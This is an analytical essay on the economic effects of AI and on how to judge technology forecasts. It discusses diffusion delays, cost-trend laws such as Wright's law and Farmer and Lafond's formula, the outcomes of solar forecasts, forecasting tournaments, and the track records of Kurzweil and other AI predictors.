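In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known account of why AI's effects should take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, not that it is unimportant. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

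Their central claim is that a technology affects the economy only after passing through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan illustrates these stages with software in slides on the same argument. Electricity went through similar stages.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Large language models |
| Product development | Generators and motors | AI code editors |
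| Early adoption | Factories replace a steam engine with a motor | Individuals make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild factories around production lines | Software tailored to each user |

Factory owners gained little from electricity at first. Nearly forty years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity. Owners had to work out by trial and error how to rearrange their buildings and give workers more freedom, which also meant hiring and training them differently.

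Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistics to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. They also describe a tool from the medical-software company Epic for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

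In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divided software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. AI speeds up writing the code, which he estimates is perhaps a third of the work. He also reported that over about two years the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply, while their reliability, which includes whether they do the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades, and thinks it would do so even if the models stopped improving.

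### A billion users and 30% more software

More than a billion people started using AI within about four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Electricity and the telephone took far longer to reach that many people, so anyone who expected AI to spread slowly among individuals was wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use a product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, and AI agents have since taken on much longer tasks. The distinction still matters, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a firm that hands its accounting over to AI each count as one user.

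Programming is a better test because programmers adopted AI early and heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

Narayanan's estimate comes close to predicting this. If coding is a third of the work and programmers do it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, they finish 27% more. Even if coding took no time, they would finish only 50% more. The close match is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range and more activity is not quite the same as more speed. But the time taken by the rest of the work would explain why a large gain in coding led to only a small gain in finished products.

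The figures have other possible explanations. Release counts leave out the programs that people write for themselves and that firms write for their own use, which AI has made much easier to write. Downloads may also have stayed flat because people have only so much time for new apps, in which case customers' time limits the software industry more than the speed of programming does.

### Could AI skip the delays?

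The AI Futures Project, the group behind the much-discussed scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI was already spreading faster than earlier technologies, including among professionals and in government. One reader responded that the relevant measure is how long people take to put real processes under an AI agent's control. He said he still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the recipients had started using email.

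The AI Futures Project also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers cannot let a car learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replied that a teenager learns to drive within hours. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because present systems need so much data, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person could avoid most of the delay.

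This is a good reply about learning to drive, but drivers also have to prove that they have learned. Governments have a century of experience with human drivers, so they license teenagers after a short test. They lack that experience with a new kind of machine and may reasonably want to watch it for longer, however quickly it learned.

Others think the dispute is entirely about ability. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) writes that if AI can do everything a person can do, but better, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. He suggests getting there by paying people to let a company record them at work, then training the next model on the recordings. But being able to do a job is not always enough to get it. A surgeon who moves to another country may wait years for a licence, and some customers will want a human priest or nursery teacher whatever a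 machine can do.

The best argument that AI could avoid the delays is that it could do the adapting too. Factories took decades to electrify partly because nobody knew how to lay out an electric factory, and partly because owners already had steam-powered ones that worked. A new firm built around AI would have no old layout to change, and a capable enough system could work out a new one itself. Competitors would have to copy the firm or close. This could happen quickly in software or advertising, where a newcomer needs little equipment and few permits. In medicine, housing and power supply, however, the argument assumes that officials will accept a machine's judgment without human approval, and that experiments and construction will speed up as much as thinking does. *AI as Social Technology* compares this kind of AI, as its prophets imagine it, to an alchemist's universal solvent that is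 poured over human institutions and leaves pure progress behind.

Slow effects so far are only weak evidence against a later jump because, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, AI could have gradual early effects and still break with past technologies. Narayanan now says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. This is a large exception, since singularitarians predict just such a discontinuity. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay, which maintained that the effects would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. He still holds that no laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work, a narrower claim that is easier to test.

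If people set the pace of change, they can also speed it up. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study such bottlenecks (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. When someone answers a promise of rapid cures by saying that clinical trials take years, the three researchers want the next question to be whether trials could be faster.

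Institutions can sometimes move quickly. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020. The government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and regulators authorised it that December. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years. The final trial, with 30,000 volunteers, still took several months because researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Millions of people then refused the vaccine.

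## How do critics tell a careful technology forecast from a speculative one?

Critics who want to separate careful forecasts from speculative ones have to look at how the forecaster arrived at the claim, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether it was careful. In January 2020, a careful forecast based on the record of earlier vaccines would have wrongly put a Covid-19 vaccine about ten years away, while someone who promised one by Christmas on a hunch would have been right. Critics disagree about what to look for in a forecaster's reasoning.

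### Where the critics draw the line

Carrico trusts the models of established disciplines but distrusts trends. He regards the scenarios that futurologists build on trends as an impoverished kind of science fiction, with scenery but no plot. He also lists promises that failed, including nuclear power too cheap to meter and the paperless office, but a list of failures can't show how often such promises fail.

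Modis accepts the use of trends in forecasting but objects to using them carelessly. He accuses singularitarians of neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. His own work shows that stating an uncertainty is not enough. He calculated two ceilings for world population. The smaller was 9 billion, while the uncertainty range for the larger began at about 440 billion. That range did not account for the uncertainty in his choice of starting date.

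The economist Daron Acemoglu separates careful forecasts from speculative ones by how far ahead they look. As Fisher and Severini recount, he limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years and doubted that anyone could say much about its later effects on research. Over ten years, he could calculate the gain by multiplying three figures. He took about 20% of the economy's tasks to be exposed to AI, expected firms to find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, and put the average saving at about 14% of costs. The result is a productivity gain of about two thirds of one per cent. Any of the three figures may be badly wrong, but readers can dispute each one separately.

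Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who has long headed the German parliament's office of technology assessment, thinks that people should assess distant visions as visions. Nobody can check today whether nanobots will reverse ageing, but people can ask which parts of the vision rest on knowledge, which express somebody's values, and how the vision affects research budgets in the meantime. This is sensible advice for a parliament, but it would be too lenient towards Kurzweil, because he attached dates to his visions and those predictions can be checked when the dates arrive.

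Some critics judge the forecasters rather than their forecasts. *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, a 2017 blog post, attacks a Boston Review article that sorted futurists into four groups and described the sex, race and wealth of each. According to the post, the article never argued that a singularity would or would not happen. As a contrast, the post describes Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who in 1733 published a novel of letters sent back from the late 1990s. Forecasts of little change need evidence too, since Madden imagined a twentieth century with no new technology, in which people still complained about Catholics.

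A forecast often passes one critic's test and fails another's. A projection of the world's temperature in 2100 passes Carrico's test, because physicists can model the causes, but it fails a ten-year limit. A forecast that extends the trend in solar panel prices for another twenty years fails both, but Modis could accept it if it included a range. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement by extending old trends from a past date and comparing the results with what happened.

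### Wright's law and 62 technologies

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern in the cost of building aeroplanes. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour needed for one more plane fell by about 20%. Wright's law, the general version, is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−w)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and w measures how fast producers learn. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80, which is Wright's 20% fall.

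The main rival is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage per year:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−at)

Under Wright's law, costs fall because people keep making the product, so progress stops if production stops. Under the generalised Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of what people do.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, which meant picking a past year, fitting each law only to the data up to that year, and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They then repeated this for other years.

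Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind because production of nearly everything in the sample had grown roughly exponentially. If x grows in proportion to e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost fall in proportion to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a equal to w times g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases.

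Carrico was wrong to dismiss trends altogether, since people can extend them with some success. But he has a point that a trend doesn't prove progress is inevitable. A chart of falling costs is equally consistent with progress happening by itself and with costs falling because companies kept building more. The chart therefore can't show that progress would continue if customers or governments lost interest.

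The test also shows that a close fit to past data is weak evidence for a forecast. One of the six laws, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined Wright's and Moore's and so had more adjustable parameters. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Kurzweil had offered the same kind of close fit as evidence for his curves.

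### How wide should the range be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how far off forecasts of a technology's cost are likely to be. They assume that the logarithm of the cost follows a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate because the cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend. If a shortage of materials raises the cost of solar panels one year, the next year's change starts from that higher cost.

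A forecast for T years ahead can go wrong in two ways. Let K be the yearly volatility, meaning the standard deviation of one year's shock. If the shocks are independent, T of them add up to a variance of K²T. The forecaster may also have the drift wrong, having estimated it from only m years of past changes. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the yearly drift grows T times as large over T years, which adds K²T²/m. The total is

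variance = K² (T + T²/m)

Suppose the log cost of a hypothetical technology has been falling by 0.10 a year, or a little under 10%, with K = 0.15 and m = 30. For T = 20, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 400/30), or 0.75, so the standard deviation is 0.87. The log cost should fall by 2, so the median forecast is e^(−2), about 14% of today's cost. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, from about 2.5% to 74% of today's cost. Even after thirty years of steady progress, a careful forecast for the next twenty must therefore allow for the cost falling by only a quarter or to a fortieth of today's level.

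Even that range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each based on only six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Their explanation is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. They added a correction for this and chose its size to match the observed errors. Within individual technologies, the tendency looked weaker than the correction requires, so the correction may also be compensating for some other source of error.

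These are the forecasts for the invented technology, as a percentage of today's cost.

| Years ahead | Median | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 30% to 123% | 24% to 154% |
| 10 | 37% | 13% to 108% | 9% to 156% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.5% to 74% | 1.3% to 136% |
| 40 | 1.8% | 0.1% to 31% | 0.04% to 88% |

With the correction, the chance that the technology will cost more in twenty years than it does today rises from about 1% to more than 4%. In the last row, which covers the same 40-year span as Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for 2045, the top of the corrected range is more than 2,000 times the bottom.

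The formula also shows that no single limit in years suits every technology. In the data, K was about 0.02 for American milk and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. By the simple formula, a forty-year forecast of the cost of milk would probably be wrong by no more than about a third, while a one-year forecast of sequencing costs could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Ten years may still be a reasonable limit for forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, which has hardly any record.

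Rates of improvement differ just as much. The cost of hard-disk storage halved about every 14 months, that of solar panels every seven years, and that of Japanese beer every 23 years. Many technologies improve by a steady percentage, but few improve as fast as computing. This weakens the argument that medicine or construction will keep up with computers because they are "exponential" too.

Farmer and Lafond's test makes costs look more predictable than they are for new technologies, because it included only technologies whose costs were clearly falling. This excluded 13 of the 66 they started with, including nuclear electricity. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the late 1950s. By 2013, the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. Nobody could have used this method in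 1960 to predict the difference, because neither technology had a cost record yet.

### How the solar forecasts turned out

Solar power is a good test because some published forecasts cover years that have now passed. Farmer and Lafond started from a 2013 solar panel price of 82 cents a watt. Their corrected formula gives a median of about 27 cents for 2024, in 2013 money, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.24. In 2024 Chinese factories were exporting panels for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 cents in 2013 money, partly because a glut had pushed prices below cost. The median was nearly four times the actual price, but the actual price was still just inside the range.

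Nagy and colleagues made the opposite error about electricity from rooftop panels. Using data up to 2009, they forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12. New large solar plants did produce electricity for about 6 cents on average that year, but Nagy and colleagues had estimated that large plants cost about two thirds as much as rooftop ones. That implies 7 to 9 cents for rooftop electricity, depending on whether one adjusts for inflation, and in the United States it cost even more. The two errors point in opposite directions partly because a rooftop system also needs wiring, permits and installation labor, whose costs fell more slowly than panel prices, so a forecast of panel prices cannot be used on its own to forecast the cost of rooftop electricity.

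Experts did worse than formulas in at least one comparison. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues compared energy cost forecasts from various past years with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' did, and their medians came closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas. But the comparison covered six technologies, and the researchers warn against concluding that formulas usually beat experts, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. For five of the six, both methods underestimated progress.

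Other solar forecasts erred in the same direction. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios that found projected costs of solar, wind and batteries were generally too high. Most of the studies expected large solar plants to cost between $160 and $630 per kilowatt by 2050, and the world average is already about $500. The article concludes that the costs forecast for 2050 have arrived decades early. That is true of the higher projections, but $500 is still about three times the lowest one.

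The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, repeatedly underestimated how many solar panels people would install. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph of the agency's yearly outlooks. In one scenario, each edition showed yearly installations staying at about their current level. Installations grew instead, and the next edition showed another nearly flat line starting from the new, higher level. Many readers used the scenario as a forecast, though the agency could fairly say that it was only a scenario, based on roughly constant policies. Still, the agency kept the flat line after installations had repeatedly risen above it. A simple extension of the trend would have done better, which counts against trusting established institutions over trends.

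Forecasters can also extend adoption trends, but this is harder because adoption eventually levels off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* shows that S-curves fitted to growing quantities tend to give poor forecasts unless the data already run past the point of fastest growth. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also finds biases in the standard way of fitting them.

Forecasters can use data on other technologies to predict how a new one will spread. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected adoption data on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. This similarity let them forecast later adoption, typically to within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 is 85,000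 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as all the useful energy people consume today, with a 90% range of 18,000 to 290,000.

That wide range is believable, but all 120 technologies are mature, so the collection leaves out those that never caught on. The method can show how fast a technology will spread if it follows the usual path, but forecasters must still estimate the chance that it will. Tankwa (2026), writing in the same field, argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves are regularities in data and do not cause anything. In a criticism that resembles Carrico's, Tankwa adds that people who forget this turn messy and political processes into "stories of inevitability".

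### When there is no price to extend

Nobody can calculate K for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, because it will happen once or never. For events like this, forecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar things happened in the past. A drug against ageing that enters human trials, for example, starts with the usual odds of success, about one in ten. Raising those odds would require evidence about the drug, such as good results in old monkeys, rather than a charismatic founder.

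Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. A forecaster estimating the chance that a machine will outperform people at all intellectual work by 2040 might look at earlier predictions of human-level AI, none of which has come true so far, and conclude that the probability is low. Another might look at how quickly AI has recently overtaken people on one test after another and arrive at a much higher probability. There is no rule for choosing between these comparisons, so a careful forecaster reports both and explains how much weight each gets.

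A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events given an 80% chance should happen. The Brier score, a fuller measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

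Suppose that four people forecast the same ten developments, and that eight of the ten happen.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every development | 0.25 |
| 100% for every development | 0.20 |
| 80% for every development | 0.16 |
| 95% for the eight that happened, 20% for the two that did not | 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 100% every time was right about eight of the ten developments but scores worse than the one who allowed for some doubt by saying 80% every time. That forecaster was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which two developments would fail. Only the last forecaster could distinguish those two from the other eight, which is why calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful.

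In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied such scores to nearly two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, which is a reason for caution about forecasts from both singularitarians and their critics.

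From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock helped lead the winning team in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The best 2%, whom he called superforecasters, mostly kept their lead from year to year, which luck would not explain. Training in base rates, working in teams and revising forecasts often in small steps all improved accuracy.

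Most of those questions had answers within a year, however. In his earlier study, Tetlock found that accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. A good record on elections and treaties may not carry over to AI either. In a tournament that Tetlock and colleagues held in 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

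### Does it help to ask more experts?

When there is neither a cost series nor a clear base rate, many writers turn to surveys. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of researchers to conclude that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini object that the survey answers may reflect those same arguments. Singularitarian ideas were widespread among AI researchers at the time, and people who take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. In the survey Bostrom conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller, only 31% of those asked responded, and about 68% of the respondents came through conferences run by the people who made the survey. Bostrom and Müller had themselves noted the problem of who chooses to respond.

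A larger survey would not necessarily help. Suppose that each expert's error has a part that all of them share, with variance c², and an individual part, with variance s². The average of n experts then has an error variance of

c² + s²/n

Asking a thousand people instead of ten nearly eliminates the errors that vary from person to person, but it doesn't reduce the errors they share. If they all read the same books, or all work for companies that profit from high expectations, their average forecast will still contain those shared errors. This has happened in an ordinary engineering field. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

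Fisher and Severini have good reason to be suspicious, but they do not show that the survey's dates were too early. They would need to show that respondents with singularitarian views gave earlier dates than the rest, or that researchers who did not answer the survey would have given later ones. Shared assumptions can also make experts too cautious, as they did with solar power. The best check is to include some questions about the near future in the same survey and score the answers when those dates arrive.

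### Seven standards

The critics and forecasters above supply most of what a careful technology forecast needs.

1. The claim is one that people can check. Tetlock's tournaments used questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.
2. It comes with a probability. Farmer and Lafond gave solar panels about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.
3. Somebody has tested the method on data that it had not already used, as Nagy and colleagues did with 62 technologies.
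4. The range widens with time, at a rate that matches past errors, as in Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula.
5. The forecaster sets out the causal steps. Carrico asks for a model of how things behave, and Tankwa warns that a curve is no substitute for one.
6. Adoption has its own forecast, separate from the one for invention. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the two can be decades apart.
7. Somebody publishes the score. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* did this for the technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs, and judged the magazine's forecasts poor.

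Hardly any forecast meets all seven standards, which apply equally to predictions that something will not happen. "Superhuman AI is 20 years away" fails most of them, whether an enthusiast or a sceptic says it.

Forecasts of an event without precedent cannot meet some of these standards. Forecasters cannot test a method on past singularities, and they don't know how fast the range of a forecast should widen. Farmer and Lafond's ranges allow for sudden changes in a trend, but only of the kind and size that their 53 technologies had gone through. If machines took over research and improved themselves, costs could change in ways unlike anything in those records, and the formula does not estimate how likely that is. A smooth record of past costs is therefore only weak evidence against such a break, and it does not support a prediction that one will come.

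No one can properly score a single probability forecast. If a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and it arrives in 2029, the 10% may have been a fair estimate of an unlikely event or a bad mistake. Forecasters can partly solve this problem by also predicting nearer steps, such as when an AI system will run a month-long research project without help. Readers can soon score several such forecasts together, but the score measures only how well the forecaster predicts the next year or two. They still have to decide how far to trust the same person's predictions about the next twenty.

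## How accurate have the forecasters and their critics been?

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Enough time has passed to check the first two lists. People who have scored the 2009 list put his success rate anywhere from 7% to 94%.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in an earlier book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, claiming a success rate of 86%. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he thought it was only a few years from coming true, which he considered close enough because he had meant his dates to refer to decades. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another of his counts, in which he found 108 predictions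 in the same book and judged 102 correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did not want to rely on any single judge, including himself, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he had nine volunteers rate 172 of Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group, from a website that rewarded volunteers with points, gave harsher ratings. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

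In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. This time 34 volunteers supplied 3,078 ratings, and half were an outright "false". Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate than those for 2009, even though the extra ten years might have given his long-term trends time to outweigh short-term noise.

Kurzweil's lowest score comes from the software engineer Dan Luu, who gives him 7% in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Kurzweil claims 86% for the same predictions. Luu's earlier *Futurist predictions* (2022) scored a series of famous futurists and found nearly all of them unreliable, including the physicist Michio Kaku, who got 3%.

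| Who scored | Year predicted | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in IEEE Spectrum | 2009 | 108 | 94% | n/a |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | 2009 | 147 | 7% | n/a |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

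Many of Kurzweil's predictions contain several claims. A lenient judge gives credit if most of them came true, and a strict judge only if all of them did. Suppose a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 42% chance of being true. All three will be true only 0.42³, or about 7%, of the time. This matches Luu's figure by coincidence, but strictness alone can produce a gap that wide. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's first assessment, disagrees with how he evaluates track records.

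Sometimes the score depends on a single word. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried computers in their shirt pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves, but those devices were not embedded in the clothing. He has a better case for his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard. It sounds false if "computer" means a laptop, but the full passage describes devices that make phone calls, give directions and reach the web. He also predicted a telephone that translates speech. Critics marked this wrong, but he was right, because a two-way Spanish–English translator for the iPhone came out in October 2009.

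The score also depends on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appeared as two predictions in Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gave Kurzweil 50% on the passage, even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

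Kurzweil's claim of 86% accuracy is not credible, but a hit rate of 30 to 40% on fairly specific ten-year predictions is well above what random guesses would achieve. But that is a very low standard, and nobody knows how a well-informed engineer would have done with the same list in 1999. Holden Karnofsky, who judged past futurists less harshly than Luu did in his blog Cold Takes, admits that there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" or a "bad" record.

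### Human-level AI, always twenty years away

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast came true in 1997, about thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2001. All four forecasts missed their dates, though some of what they described has since happened.

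Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, most commonly for a date 15 to 25 years ahead. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong describes a similar stereotype, that forecasters put any new technology 20 to 30 years away, which is near enough for people to worry about and late enough for the forecaster to have retired. If forecasters keep choosing the same distance decade after decade, they are not using new evidence to close in on a date. That counts against their method, but a later prediction could still be right.

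Armstrong also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. He compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy at the time of the prediction. If the law held, the predicted dates would cluster just before the predictors' expected deaths, but they did not. A critic can still find individual cases that seem to fit. By ordinary life tables, an American man of Kurzweil's age in 1999 could expect to live until the mid-2020s, which is close to his date of 2029 for the Turing test but nearly twenty years before his date for the singularity.

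The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was wrong because of a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) traced the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong's new analysis, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, shows that people working on general AI gave early dates, much as futurists did, and that the group outside the main categories gave later ones. This does not show that the specialists knew more, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

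The 2012 study's collection of predictions probably overstates how optimistic the field was. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. But the study counted the whole survey as one prediction, with the same weight as a single enthusiast's. People quote Simon and Minsky because they were famous and wrong, while the cautious answers in Michie's survey were less memorable.

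Several of the dated claims by Vinge and Kurzweil are still open.

| Claim | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain | About 2010 | Reached in 2011 |
| Kurzweil: effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Missed if it means models of the brain, arguable if any capable software counts |
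| Kurzweil: nanotechnology that makes almost any product | 2020s | Open for three more years, with no such machine in sight |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: links between the neocortex and the cloud | 2030s | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test is already close to coming true. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which give judges much more chance to find a weakness. It is fairer to leave Vinge's forecast open, because he did not limit it to one field, though someone who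 thinks superhuman mathematics is enough could say it has come true.

### How the sceptics did

In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Several of those 38 concerned AI, including four about benchmarks: three on tests of language models and one on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

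| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the specialists gave the actual outcome nearly four times the probability the superforecasters did, but still only 8.6%. All four questions depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four, and a single result favours the specialists' view of AI by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would raise that to about 65 to 1, but this would be valid only if the questions were independent.

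*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest with a similar outcome, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low. The superforecasters missed by the most, as their general forecasting skill did not make up for a mistaken view of AI.

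Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, but the superforecasters were closer than the specialists. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the specialists' was 60 times too high. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

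Dale Carrico made no numerical forecast, but in 2013 he wrote that the champions of AI had "always only failed" when they expected it to arrive soon. He was right about the history. He then argued that, if their assumptions were as misguided as they seemed, Moore's law would no more produce a superintelligent AI any time soon than a growing pile of sand or abacuses would. In 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Carrico could correctly reply that better methods were needed as well as more transistors, that "any time soon" had no date, and that nobody has yet built a machine that surpasses people at everything. But Kurzweil offers the same kind of defence for his computers in clothing, and someone who relied on Carrico's comparison in 2013 would have been badly unprepared for what followed.

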